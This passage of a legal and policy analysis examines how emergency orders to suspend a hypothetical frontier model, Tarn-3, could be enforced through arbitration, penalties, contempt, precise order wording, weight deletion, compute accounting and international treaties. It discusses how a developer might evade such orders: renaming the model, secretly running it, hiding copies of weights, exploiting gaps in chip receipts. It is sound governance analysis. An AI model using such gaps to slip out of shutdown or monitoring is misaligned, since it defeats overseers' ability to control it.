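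| Issue an order at once, with government review later | Unlawful on the Fifth Circuit's reasoning; defensible on the Sixth's; doubtful in Washington if the order does serious damage before review |
| Sue a developer without government permission | Unlawful on the Fifth Circuit's reasoning |

Giving IVOs direct power would therefore save only the time an official needs to read and sign a proposal, which could be an hour, and that is not worth years of litigation. Another reason to keep a public official in charge is that the developer chooses and pays its IVO. The bill forbids a developer to tie its separate compliance auditor's fee to the audit's results, but leaves IVOs' conflicts of interest to later regulations.

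If an IVO issued binding orders, its leaders might also need a government appointment. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* argues that anyone who holds a continuing position with significant federal power is an officer of the United States, whatever the body calls itself. The Fifth Circuit disagreed because it considered the horseracing authority private. If the Cato Institute is right, the President, a department head or a court would have to appoint an assessor who could suspend a frontier model.

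Consent would not reliably solve these problems. People in horseracing have to agree to obey the Authority's rules, and the Fifth Circuit counted that agreement as part of the injury that entitled them to sue. An arbitration clause that Tarn could refuse would be legally stronger, since the panel would be using power that Tarn had given it.

### Tarn refuses an award

Suppose Tarn joined a voluntary certification scheme last year in return for protection from lawsuits. Its contract with the certifier sends disputes about dangerous models to three arbitrators in New York, who must decide within seven days. The contract covers internal use, allows a court to enter judgment, and keeps the panel in office until it has approved any repairs.

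On Friday the certifier asks the panel to take Tarn-3 offline. The panel hears both sides on Wednesday, including an expert who testifies for Tarn about what is in the textbooks. The next Friday it orders Tarn to stop all use of the model within 24 hours, except for testing new safeguards. On Saturday Tarn announces that the panel has misunderstood the science, and keeps selling the model.

The certifier can withdraw Tarn's certificate that afternoon. It needs a court order to stop the model, so on Monday it applies to the federal court in New York to confirm the award. The court has jurisdiction because the two companies are from different states and a great deal of money is at stake. The Act gives Tarn three months to ask the court to set the award aside, but the judge can confirm it sooner, so Tarn has to raise its objections now.

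Tarn's argument about the science will fail, because error is not a ground for refusing to confirm the award. Signing only to get protection from lawsuits is not duress either, since Tarn could have done business without the certificate. It would have a better case if the panel had refused to hear its expert, or if the chair had hidden a consulting contract with a rival. If the contract Tarn signed had covered only models on sale to customers, the judge could strike out the ban on internal use and confirm the rest.

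Once the judge confirms the award and orders Tarn to comply, further defiance is contempt. An appeal would not automatically suspend the order. If getting the order took three weeks from the award, Tarn would earn $84 million in the meantime, so the certifier should also ask for a temporary injunction on Monday. In an emergency, an order from the Secretary would still be faster, since it would bind Tarn on service. The award is better suited to a dispute over whether a repaired filter is good enough.

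Tarn could also try filing for bankruptcy before the hearing, which would automatically halt most claims against it. The Supreme Court agreed in November 2026 to decide whether that halt overrides an agreement to arbitrate, according to Vladeck's *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*. A private certifier might need the bankruptcy judge's permission to continue, but a public regulator generally would not, because the law exempts government action to protect public safety. That exemption does not cover collecting a fine.

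## Penalties, contempt and proof that a model has been stopped

Once an order binds Tarn, its managers can compare Tarn-3's daily earnings with the penalties they might owe for keeping it online. Under the FRONTIER Act, anyone who violates an emergency order could owe up to $10 million per violation, and the U.S. House text counts each day of a continuing violation separately. The Future of Life Institute explains that the EU's maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

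### What defiance costs

The effect depends heavily on the company's size. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026), so the table compares Tarn with a developer of that size.

| | Tarn | Developer with $50 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per day | $4 million | $137 million |
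| FRONTIER Act maximum for one violation lasting one day | $10 million (250% of the day's revenue) | $10 million (about 7% of the day's revenue) |
| EU maximum fine | $44 million | $1.5 billion |
| EU maximum in days of revenue | About 11 | About 11 |

The EU maximum of 3% of annual turnover is about eleven days' revenue for any company, unless its turnover is below €500 million and the €15 million figure applies. The American penalty is a fixed sum, so it would be ruinous for Tarn but a modest running cost for the larger company. At one violation a day, the larger company could defy an emergency order for 150 days before its penalties reached the $1.5 billion that the Commission could impose in a single decision.

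These figures assume one violation a day, the maximum penalty each time, and a developer whose whole revenue comes from the suspended model. The bill does not specify how to count violations. If a court treated public sales and internal use as separate violations, the larger developer would owe up to $20 million a day. If the court counted each customer as a violation, the total could exceed the company's revenue. In *United States v. Reader's Digest* (1981), a federal appeals court treated each of nearly 18 million mailings as a separate violation of an FTC order. The company paid only $1.75 million, because judges can set a total far below the maximum.

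Revenue also overstates what a company gains by disobeying. Suppose the suspended model brings in a fifth of the $50 billion, and running it costs 60 cents for every dollar of sales. Keeping it online would then earn about $11 million a day, barely more than one daily penalty. But the company might fear losing customers for good if the model went offline, which would make defiance more attractive.

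The EU bases its maximum fine on the preceding year's turnover, which favours fast-growing companies. If the larger developer's revenue had doubled in a year, its maximum fine would be $750 million, or about five and a half days of current revenue.

Tarn would lose money by openly defying an emergency order, but secret defiance might be profitable. If each day of secret defiance is worth $4 million and risks a $10 million penalty, Tarn profits on average whenever the chance of having to pay is below 40 percent. Tarn could hardly sell a model to the public in secret, so it would more likely be tempted to let its engineers keep using Tarn-3 internally.

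Congress could make the penalty effective against companies of any size by setting it at $10 million or twice the model's revenue for that day, whichever is higher.

### Prison and contempt

A company can treat a fine as a business expense, but an executive must serve a prison sentence personally. The FRONTIER Act sets a prison term of up to ten years for anyone who wilfully violates an emergency order, or who wilfully directs, induces or procures a violation. A chief executive who told engineers to keep Tarn-3 running would risk prison, as would engineers who complied. "Wilfully" usually means that the person knew the conduct was unlawful, so an engineer who honestly misread the order would have a defence. The criminal fine is only $1 million per violation, although general federal sentencing law lets a court fine offenders up to twice what they gained.

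The threat of prison would probably have most of its effect inside the company, because it would give an engineer a strong reason to refuse if a manager wanted to keep a suspended model running. The EU's rules on general-purpose models do not threaten individuals with prison.

Once a judge has ordered Tarn to comply, the court can hold it in contempt for disobeying. A civil contempt penalty lasts until the company obeys, and the FRONTIER Act's $10 million limit does not apply to it. In 1988 a federal judge fined the city of Yonkers, New York, for refusing to carry out a housing desegregation order. The fine started at $100 and doubled daily until an appeals court capped it at $1 million a day. The city gave in that September. Without a cap, a fine like this would exceed the larger developer's daily revenue of $137 million on the twenty-second day.

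A judge can also jail a company officer who is able to comply with an order but hasn't, and release them once they do. But in *Spallone v. United States* (1990), which arose from the Yonkers dispute, the Supreme Court held that the judge should have waited to see whether fining the city worked before fining individual councillors. The Court was concerned about interfering with elected legislators, so company directors could expect less protection.

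Criminal contempt punishes disobedience that has already happened, and it requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Judges cannot always avoid that requirement by calling a fine civil. In *Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), a judge had set fines in advance for each breach of a detailed injunction against a striking union, and the fines reached $52 million. The Supreme Court held that they were criminal and required a jury trial. An order to switch off a model requires one definite act, so a daily fine for failing to do it would be easier to defend as civil.

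A judge can keep raising a civil contempt fine until the defendant complies, so getting a court order quickly may matter more against a very large developer than the size of the penalty in the statute.

### What the order has to specify

Courts punish disobedience only if the order was clear. In 1967 the Supreme Court overturned a contempt finding against a dockworkers' union because the trial judge had told it to comply with an arbitrator's award without explaining what it had to do. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires an injunction to describe what it forbids in reasonable detail, and not just by referring to another document. A judge enforcing Friday's letter, or an arbitration award against Tarn, would have to write out what Tarn must do.

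The Supreme Court is now considering whether a judge can punish conduct that an injunction does not mention. In 2021, after the games company Epic sued Apple, a California judge ordered Apple to let app developers direct customers to other ways of paying. Apple allowed the links but charged a fee of 12 to 27 percent on purchases made through them, according to MacRumors' *Apple Asks Supreme Court to Review App Store Contempt Ruling* (2026). It also restricted where the links could appear and added a warning screen, which the judge found was designed to deter users, as Perez recounts. In April 2025 she held Apple in contempt and barred it from charging any fee on such purchases. The appeals court upheld the contempt finding but thought Apple should be able to charge a reasonable fee.

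In June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to decide, in a dispute between Apple and Epic Games, whether violating an injunction's "spirit" is enough for contempt or whether the order must clearly forbid the precise conduct (Mondaq, *U.S. Supreme Court Will Consider Challenge To Contempt Order*). Apple relies on an old rule that a court cannot find contempt if there is a "fair ground of doubt" about the violation (PocketGamer.biz, *Epic Games tells Supreme Court that Apple was rightly held in contempt*). Epic replied on 13 November that Apple's standard would produce "a never-ending game of whack-a-mole" (quoted in Atkins, 2026, *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'*). Epic could still win on a narrower ground, because the trial judge found that Apple had also violated the injunction's literal text.

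The Solicitor General, who represents the US government in the Supreme Court, did not take sides but agreed with Apple that the spirit of an injunction is the wrong standard for contempt, according to AppleInsider's *Amicus briefs show strong support of Apple's arguments* (2026). If the Court agrees, government lawyers would have to meet the stricter standard when enforcing an emergency order.

Narrow wording in an injunction has defeated a contempt finding before. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a judge blocked the Interior Department's six-month ban on deepwater drilling. The department withdrew the ban and issued another with the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed the finding because the injunction applied only to the original ban, Perez explains. Tarn could try something similar by retiring Tarn-3 and releasing an almost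 identical Tarn-3.1. The FRONTIER Act automatically extends an emergency order to modified models, but the judge should copy that extension into the injunction so that contempt covers them too.

The following wording would leave Tarn less room for argument.

| Point to settle | Wording that invites a dispute | Clearer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Model | "Tarn-3" | Tarn-3 under any name, including every saved version of its weights |
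| Copies | "Tarn's systems" | All copies that Tarn controls, including backups, rented cloud servers and staff computers |
| Uses | "Stop selling the model" | Give no access to anyone, paid or free, including staff, except for listed safety tests |
| Tasks under way | No mention | Cancel pending actions and disconnect the model from outside tools |
| Successors | "Similar models" | Fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of Tarn-3, and Tarn-4 by name |
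| Deadline | "Promptly" | Noon on Saturday, Washington time |

Distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, is likely to cause the most disputes. The bill covers a later model trained "in substantial part" on the suspended one. If 8 percent of Tarn-4's training data came from Tarn-3, lawyers could plausibly argue either way, and the uncertainty might protect Tarn from contempt. The Secretary can avoid the problem by amending the order to name Tarn-4.

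Tasks under way matter because many customers use models as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Perez lists six places to interrupt an agent: the model itself, its connections to outside tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. Usually no single company controls all six. If Tarn only stops Tarn-3 from answering, a customer's program may still carry out instructions the model has already issued, such as placing an order or deleting a file.

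### Orders to delete a model

Suspension leaves the weights on Tarn's servers, so a regulator may prefer to have them destroyed. The FTC has obtained such orders against companies that built models from improperly collected data. The photo-storage company Everalbum had trained a face-recognition model on its users' pictures without proper consent. Deleting only the pictures would have left it with the model, so in 2021 the FTC also ordered it to delete any model or algorithm developed from its users' biometric data. In 2024, a court ordered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete photographs collected for facial recognition, along with any models derived from them, and banned it from using facial recognition in its shops for five years.

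Everalbum had 90 days to delete its models and Rite Aid had 45. Each then had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. Perez considers verification the main difficulty with these orders, because they rely on the company's own certification.

An outsider who watches Tarn delete a file still cannot confirm that no other copy exists. If Tarn-3 has a trillion parameters stored at one byte each, the whole model takes up a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Investigators who find a suspicious file can compare its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, with the hash of the original. A match identifies an exact copy, but changing even one weight produces a different hash. After further training, a copy may be hard to recognise at all.

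A sworn certificate is still worth having. Tarn's engineers know better than any inspector where the copies are, and whoever signs the certificate could be prosecuted for lying. But perjury requires a knowingly false statement, so Tarn could have a manager who knows little about its backups sign. The order should require the signatory to list every system that held the weights, explain how staff searched for others, and give the date of each deletion.

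Deletion is rarely the right response to an emergency. If the testers were wrong, Tarn would have to retrain the model, possibly at enormous cost. Its engineers also need the weights to test a repair, and investigators may need them as evidence. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act allows only suspension or restriction. The AI Kill Switch Act, the House bill that would give shutdown powers to the Department of Homeland Security, would require developers to preserve the weights when officials order a stop. A sensible compromise would be to encrypt the weights and divide the key between Tarn and the oversight body, so that neither could use them alone, although this would not reveal a copy Tarn had hidden.

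### Checking that a model is off

American courts require clear and convincing evidence of disobedience to find civil contempt. Public use of Tarn-3 is fairly easy to detect. Officials can open ordinary accounts and ask Tarn's other products questions to which Tarn-3 gives distinctive answers. This could expose a renamed model, unless Tarn had trained it to answer differently.

Internal use is much harder to detect, and section 8 gives the Secretary no power to inspect Tarn's offices or computers. The bill gives its strongest rights of access to IVOs, which only very large developers have to hire. Even those developers may impose reasonable security rules on the IVO, though the IVO must describe any material limit on its access in its report. The Attorney General could seek an inspection during a lawsuit against Tarn, but would first need enough evidence to sue.

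The Secretary could avoid this problem with an order that banned all internal use except safety tests on machines that send their records directly to the Commerce Department. Tarn would have to accept these terms to test a repair. Running the model without records would then violate the order, whatever Tarn had used it for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar rule for treaties, under which refusing to cooperate with inspectors could count as a violation even if the inspectors never find the hidden activity.

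Ordinary logs are weaker evidence because Tarn's own engineers could edit them or switch them off. Copies sent to an outside custodian as the logs are created would be harder to falsify. A cloud provider's bills are also independent of Tarn, but they show how many chips it rented, not which model it ran.

*Compute accounting* means accounting for everything a company's chips did, to try to prove that the company did not run a particular model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that would issue a secure receipt for each job. If the receipts covered all the available computing time and none was for Tarn-3, that model could not have run on those chips.

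Suppose Tarn has 10,000 chips, which provide 240,000 chip-hours a day, and the receipts account for 99 percent of them. The missing 2,400 chip-hours might be maintenance or idle time. But if a small team could run Tarn-3 on 16 chips, a hidden copy would need 384 chip-hours a day, so the missing hours could conceal six copies. The method also cannot detect chips the inspectors do not know about.

Baker and colleagues studied only activities that use thousands of chips for several months, so their study would not cover a small hidden copy of a model. They interviewed 18 experts and examined six ways of checking compliance, including security features in chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure power use. They concluded that developers could probably evade the technical methods until much more research was done, but that whistleblower programmes and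 staff interviews needed little preparation.

A more recent survey, Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), is only slightly more encouraging. Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or control models while they are running. The basic technology for fifteen was already in commercial use, but that rating assumed the company running the model would cooperate. A company defying an order might lie about which model it was running or tamper with the system that reports it. Ansari assigned the ratings himself, and a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

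For now, people are probably the best source of evidence about internal use. Dozens of Tarn's engineers might notice that Tarn-3 was still running, and the threat of ten years in prison gives them a reason to report it. The FRONTIER Act would be stronger if it protected engineers who report violations. Anthropic and OpenAI have also agreed to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Evaluators with an employee's access could notice if a model that was supposed to be off was still running. But Perez notes that the arrangement rests on contracts, so no law requires the companies to continue it.

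A court can impose supervision on a company that has not agreed to it. In 2002, at the end of the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft, a judge approved a committee of three technical experts with access to the company's source code, and the supervision lasted until 2011. A similar monitor could visit Tarn's data centres, question its staff and report to the judge. Appointing one would take time, so a monitor would be more useful during a long suspension than on the first weekend. The monitor might also miss a copy on a drive in somebody's desk, but a few engineers using it in secret would be much less dangerous than a public service with millions of users.

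### Weights that are already public

None of these checks would help much if Tarn had published the weights. Suppose 10,000 people downloaded Tarn-3 in its first week. Even if officials persuaded 99.9 percent of them to delete it, ten people would still have copies that no order to Tarn could remove, and any of them could put the model online again.

Tarn cannot control what people do with their copies either. Ansari found that a service provider's controls are much less effective when people run a model on their own machines, and that fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into the model.

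A government can still make the weights harder to find by acting against the websites that distribute them. In *Google Spain* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that a search engine may have to remove links to a page from searches for a person's name, even if the page stays online. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. A similar duty could apply to sites that host AI models, although compressed or fine-tuned versions would be harder to identify than exact copies.

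Removing most copies of an intimate image clearly helps, because each additional viewer adds to the harm, but a model that assists in making weapons might do its harm through a single copy held by someone who wants to build one. Removal would still be worth attempting, because the amateurs whom Tarn-3 helps most may also be the people least able to find a hidden copy and run it. A very large model needs a server with several specialised chips, which many amateurs would have to rent. This obstacle will shrink as developers learn to fit the same capabilities into models that run on ordinary computers.

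The oversight body therefore needs to act before the weights become public. The FRONTIER Act may give it very little time, because a developer can publish the required transparency report when it releases the model. Large developers must also send the Under Secretary a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and these summaries might provide some warning. A rule requiring several weeks' notice before a developer releases any weights would let the Secretary issue an order while Tarn still held every copy.

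## Orders against developers and models in other countries

Suppose Friday's letter had come from a British oversight body instead of the US Secretary of Commerce. No such body exists, but suppose Parliament had created one under an Act covering any model on sale to people in Britain. Its order would be valid under British law, but Tarn could probably ignore it. British customers provide $200,000 of Tarn's $4 million in daily revenue, but the company is based in San Francisco and has no office, staff or bank account in Britain.

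### Making a rule and enforcing it

International law gives states more freedom to make rules about foreign conduct than to enforce them. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory without permission. The court left states fairly free to apply their own laws, at home, to events abroad.

Many countries now regulate foreign companies that sell to their residents. In July 2026 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, applied EU law to the American company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, which had no office in the EU. According to Mondaq's *When AI Meets Children*, it was enough that people in Italy could use the service and that it was available in Italian. By the same reasoning, Britain can make rules for Tarn.

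British bailiffs cannot enter Tarn's premises in San Francisco, though, so the British body would need an American court's help. American courts have refused since the 1820s to enforce other countries' penal laws. The Supreme Court held in *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892) that a law is penal in this sense if it punishes an offence against the public rather than compensating a private person. A regulator's fine fits that description well. English judges take a similar view of foreign taxes. In *Government of India v Taylor* (1955), the House of Lords refused to let India collect tax from an English company that had sold its business in Delhi.

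A judge who collected a fine for a foreign government would be carrying out that government's policy. The judge would also have to decide which foreign policies deserved help, and each refusal could cause a diplomatic quarrel. Treaties have not solved the problem of collecting fines abroad. The law firm Katten points out that the 2019 Hague Convention on foreign judgments excludes administrative matters, so Ofcom may struggle to use it.

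A foreign arbitration award avoids most of these difficulties, because the court holds the loser to its own promise, usually for the benefit of a private party. The New York Convention obliges most countries to enforce such awards. If Tarn had signed an arbitration agreement as a condition of selling in Britain, a London award might be easier to enforce in California than an order under an Act of Parliament.

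Turning the British order into a court order would not help much, because many courts are even more reluctant to enforce foreign injunctions than foreign money judgments. In *Pro Swing v. Elta Golf* (2006), Canada's Supreme Court accepted that Canadian judges could sometimes enforce foreign judgments that did not involve money, but it refused to enforce an Ohio court's contempt order because contempt is partly criminal. A London judge could hold Tarn in contempt, but that would have little effect in San Francisco.

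### Ofcom's fines against 4chan

4chan is an American internet forum with no staff or property abroad. According to Katten, Ofcom says the forum has 1.4 million British users a month. In April 2025 Ofcom demanded a copy of the forum's assessment of the risk from illegal content, and received no reply. It fined 4chan £20,000 on 13 October, plus daily penalties that totalled £6,000.

Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) records a second set of fines, totalling £520,000, on 19 March 2026. This included £450,000 for failing to keep children away from pornography. Further penalties of £800 a day could run until 1 June, adding about £48,000 if 4chan did nothing.

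4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had already sued Ofcom in Washington in August 2025, arguing that its demands violated their right to free speech under the US Constitution. On 15 September 2026, Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case because American law generally gives foreign governments and their agencies immunity from lawsuits. The forums had relied on an exception for commercial activity, but he held that Ofcom's actions were regulatory, not commercial. He said the forums were using American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield to protect themselves" (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*).

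The judge did not decide whether Ofcom could collect its fines in the United States. However, Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, quotes him as observing that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution and need not enforce penal judgments at all. Byrne is 4chan's lawyer, so he is not a neutral source. The judge's comments don't bind later courts, but they follow well-established law.

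Ofcom can fine 4chan but has little prospect of collecting the money. On 20 October its chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee that if foreign courts got in the way, there would come a point where "we won't be able to recover that money", according to LBC's *Tech firms have paid just two of 11 online safety fines*. Byrne, 4chan's lawyer, considers the case effectively over. Ofcom could still ask a British court to have the site blocked in Britain, and he says 4chan is prepared for that.

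By late October Ofcom had fined 11 companies a total of about £7 million under the Online Safety Act, and only two had paid. Yet nine of the 11 had introduced the protections Ofcom wanted or withdrawn from Britain, Dawes said in LBC's *Ofcom ‘chasing down’ unpaid social media fines*. Ofcom later fined four more pornography providers a total of £875,000, and all their sites now block British visitors, Cybernews' *Ofcom hits porn sites with $1.1M in fines over age verification failures* reports.

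If a pornography site leaves Britain, most British children can no longer see it, so Ofcom has largely succeeded even if it never collects the fine. Withdrawal from Britain would be a poor result in the case of Tarn-3, because Tarn could block British visitors by Saturday and continue helping an amateur in another country make a biological weapon. The resulting disease could still reach Britain.

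### Italy's order against DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Garante asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected and where it stored them. The two companies that run DeepSeek replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them, with immediate effect, to limit their processing of Italian users' data, and opened an investigation.

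DeepSeek's argument that EU law did not apply to it was weak. EU data protection law covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, and Italians had been downloading the app. But even if the Garante had won on that point, it could not have enforced its order against computers or managers in Hangzhou. The order also covered users' data, not the model. DeepSeek had published the weights of its main models, so anyone in Italy could run a copy without sending the company any data.

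The Garante's July 2026 annual report listed the limit among its measures from the previous year, according to Punto Informatico's *Relazione annuale Garante Privacy*. Public reports do not show whether the limit is still in force or whether DeepSeek ever accepted the Garante's authority.

DeepSeek was more cooperative with Italy's competition authority, which began investigating in June 2025 whether the company warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent facts. Mondaq's *Transparency Of Information And Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that the authority closed the case that December by accepting DeepSeek's commitments. DeepSeek had 90 days to add warnings in Italian and take steps to make its models invent facts less often. Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments to warn of AI 'hallucination'* confirms that the commitments are binding.

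Within a year, DeepSeek had gone from denying that it operated in Italy to making promises to an Italian regulator. The low cost of a warning banner probably explains much of the difference. The case is weak evidence that a foreign developer would withdraw a profitable model on request.

### What regulators use instead

A regulator that cannot reach a foreign developer can still control access to its own market. The British body could forbid local businesses to buy Tarn-3, and the ban would bind them without Tarn's cooperation. Whether it would persuade Tarn to stop the model worldwide depends on how long the ban lasts and how quickly Tarn can repair the model. A year out of Britain would cost Tarn $73 million (365 days at $200,000 a day), which is about 18 days of worldwide revenue. Tarn would therefore lose less by switching the model off everywhere if it could fix the safeguards in two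 weeks, but it would leave Britain if the repair would take two months.

A country with a large market can win such a contest. In August 2024 a Brazilian Supreme Court judge ordered internet providers to block X, which had refused to suspend certain accounts and had closed its Brazilian office. The judge also froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, a satellite company with the same main owner. X had more than 20 million users in Brazil. It appointed a local representative, complied with the court's demands and paid its fines, and the judge lifted the block after 39 days. Tarn, however, has no related company with money in Britain that a court could freeze.

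The AI Act requires a foreign developer to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it puts a general-purpose model on the market there. Some open-source models are exempt, but not those with systemic risk. The representative keeps the model's technical documents and answers the AI Office's questions. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

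A local representative makes it easier to serve an order on a foreign developer and obtain documents, but may be a small agency with no control over the developer's servers. Punishing the representative for the developer's disobedience would also be unfair. In *Rondon v LexisNexis* (2021), the English High Court held that a data protection representative was not liable for its client's breaches. A developer can also neglect to appoint a representative. Character.AI's operator appointed one late, and Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reports that its fine for this and several other breaches was only €158,000.

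Regulators can often reach the companies that distribute a developer's service more easily than the developer itself. After DeepSeek declined to withdraw its app in Germany, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content in June 2025. This did not require DeepSeek's cooperation, but it left two American companies to decide whether to remove the app.

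Intermediaries sometimes give in without a court order. In October 2026 a contractor for the US Department of Homeland Security asked FlokiNET, an Icelandic hosting company, to take down a site that published a leaked list of the department's employees. FlokiNET refused, but CentralNic, the British company that had registered the site's address, took the site down, according to *Team America* by FIRE, an American free-speech group. The site soon came back under another company's domain. FIRE does not know whether the contractor had approached CentralNic.

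A host that has thousands of AI chips would be harder to replace than a web address, so a cloud provider is a better target than a domain company. If Tarn's provider had a data centre near London, the British body could order it to stop running Tarn-3 there. The provider could then serve the same customers from Virginia, unless British internet companies blocked the connection. A worldwide order to the provider would meet the same resistance as one to Tarn. In 2017 Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order requiring Google to remove a company's websites from its search results everywhere. Later that year, a federal judge in California blocked enforcement of the order in the United States.

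Ofcom wants stronger powers over intermediaries. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Griffiths (2026) suggested letting courts make orders against a site's business partners solely because the site had not paid a fine. He also suggested "dynamic" orders, which could extend to copies of a blocked site without another hearing, and advance orders against sites that have left Britain but could easily return. Dynamic orders would help an AI regulator if Tarn kept moving its model to new web addresses.

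Seizing assets works well against a company that has assets in the regulator's country. Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn't pay a fine* explains that Ofcom can turn a fine into a court debt and send bailiffs to seize property in Britain. If a company has no property there, Ofcom may have to hire specialists abroad to look for assets and for people it can serve with court papers. Tarn has no property in Britain, but its customers there may owe it money, perhaps about $6 million at a time if they pay monthly. An English court can order local debtors to pay a creditor instead, but this would probably work only once, because Tarn would start demanding payment in advance.

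A legislature could prepare for this by requiring each foreign developer to leave a deposit before it enters the market. If the deposit were $50 million, Tarn would lose more than twelve days' revenue by defying an order. Small developers might not be able to afford that much, so the amount should depend on worldwide revenue.

A government can also act against foreign executives when they travel. Katten warns that people who face criminal liability under the Online Safety Act risk arrest if they visit Britain. Tarn's chief executive could avoid Britain fairly easily, but perhaps not every country that would extradite people there.

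Companies with a large local business usually contest orders in court instead of ignoring them, as Meta, TikTok and X did with Ofcom's information requests. For a developer with no local presence, a long exclusion from the market is probably the strongest threat, but it only works if the developer wants to come back.

### Treaties that make national courts enforce a decision

Governments can agree by treaty to make an outside tribunal's decisions enforceable in their own courts. An international AI oversight body could use such a treaty to enforce orders against Tarn in San Francisco. The ICSID Convention of 1965, which covers disputes between governments and foreign investors, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea are precedents. The table compares them with the New York Convention on arbitration awards.

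| | New York Convention | ICSID Convention, Article 54 | Law of the Sea Convention, Annex VI, Article 39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Arbitrators | Tribunals set up under the convention | Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of an international court in Hamburg |
| What national courts enforce | Payment or other action | Payment only | Any decision of the Chamber |
| How they treat the decision | As an award, with a few grounds for refusal | As a final judgment of a national court | As a judgment or order of the country's highest court |
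| Public-policy exception | Yes | No | None stated |
| Use so far | Very common | Many awards, mostly against governments | Almost untested |

ICSID awards can be enforced despite strong political opposition. In 2013 a tribunal ordered Romania to compensate the Micula brothers, Swedish investors in food factories, after it withdrew tax incentives early. The European Commission decided that paying them would be unlawful state aid. The UK Supreme Court still allowed the brothers to enforce the award in Britain in 2020, because Britain had accepted its ICSID duties before it joined the European Economic Community.

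Collecting an award can still be hard. In 2023 Australia's High Court held that state immunity did not stop Australian courts from recognising an ICSID award against Spain, but it left intact Spain's immunity from seizure of its property. Tarn is a private company and could claim neither immunity.

Article 54 covers only the monetary part of an award. A treaty that copied it would let an international body collect a fine from Tarn, but it would not let the body get a Californian judge to order Tarn-3 switched off. The same limit applies to European Commission decisions.

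The seabed treaty is a better model because it covers orders to act or stop. It created the International Seabed Authority to control mining beyond any country's waters. A mining company needs a contract with the Authority and the sponsorship of a member state, so it has accepted the system before it starts work. The Authority's council can issue emergency orders to suspend mining that threatens serious harm to the marine environment. These orders can take effect before the company has exhausted its legal remedies, although the Authority normally has to wait until then to suspend a contract as a punishment.

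National courts have to enforce the Chamber's decisions, but not the council's emergency orders. If a company kept mining despite an emergency order, the Authority would first need a ruling from the Chamber. An AI treaty could shorten this step by giving the international judges a few days to confirm an emergency order. Once they confirmed it, any member's courts would enforce it.

The United States never joined the seabed convention, and in April 2025 President Trump told officials to speed up American permits for mining the international seabed without the Authority's approval. An AI treaty without the United States would similarly have little direct effect on Tarn.

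Even if the United States joined a treaty creating the oversight body, American courts might not enforce the body's orders. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a ruling of the International Court of Justice was not automatically enforceable in American courts, although the United States had promised by treaty to comply with it. The Court noted that Congress can make international decisions enforceable by statute, as it did for investment arbitration awards under the ICSID Convention. An AI treaty would need a similar statute.

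### Proposals for AI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, has drafted a much broader treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting progress towards AI that exceeds humans at all cognitive tasks. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval. Nobody could keep more than about 16 advanced chips, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

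The coalition would first limit outsiders' access to chips and the equipment for making them. If a country or group still worked towards superintelligence, members would turn to diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans, and could then take other measures to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. None of these steps depends on a court, which makes sense against a government that hides a training project, since no judge could make it obey. But sanctions would be a slow and clumsy way to take one company's product offline within days.

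The draft relies on national laws to control what people in each member country do. It would preserve access to current AI applications, so its training limits alone would not take Tarn-3 offline. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

A group at Oxford has suggested relying on domestic law, which needs less agreement between governments. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) summarises expert advice from a meeting about a bill the British government was then planning. British law would cover foreign developers, but officials would accept credible safety assurances from regulators abroad where possible. Officials would keep the power to act directly in an emergency against companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects"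 on Britain. Caputo and colleagues also hope for a "London Effect", in which foreign developers and governments adopt well-designed British rules without Britain having to impose them.

Relying on foreign regulators would avoid duplicate testing and many conflicts. It would not help much with Tarn today, because federal review in the United States is voluntary and no American regulator can vouch that Tarn-3 is safe. Britain would therefore have to use its emergency power. The clause would establish that British law applied to Tarn, which Tarn's lawyers might not dispute, but it would not make an American court enforce the order.

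### The sovereignty objection

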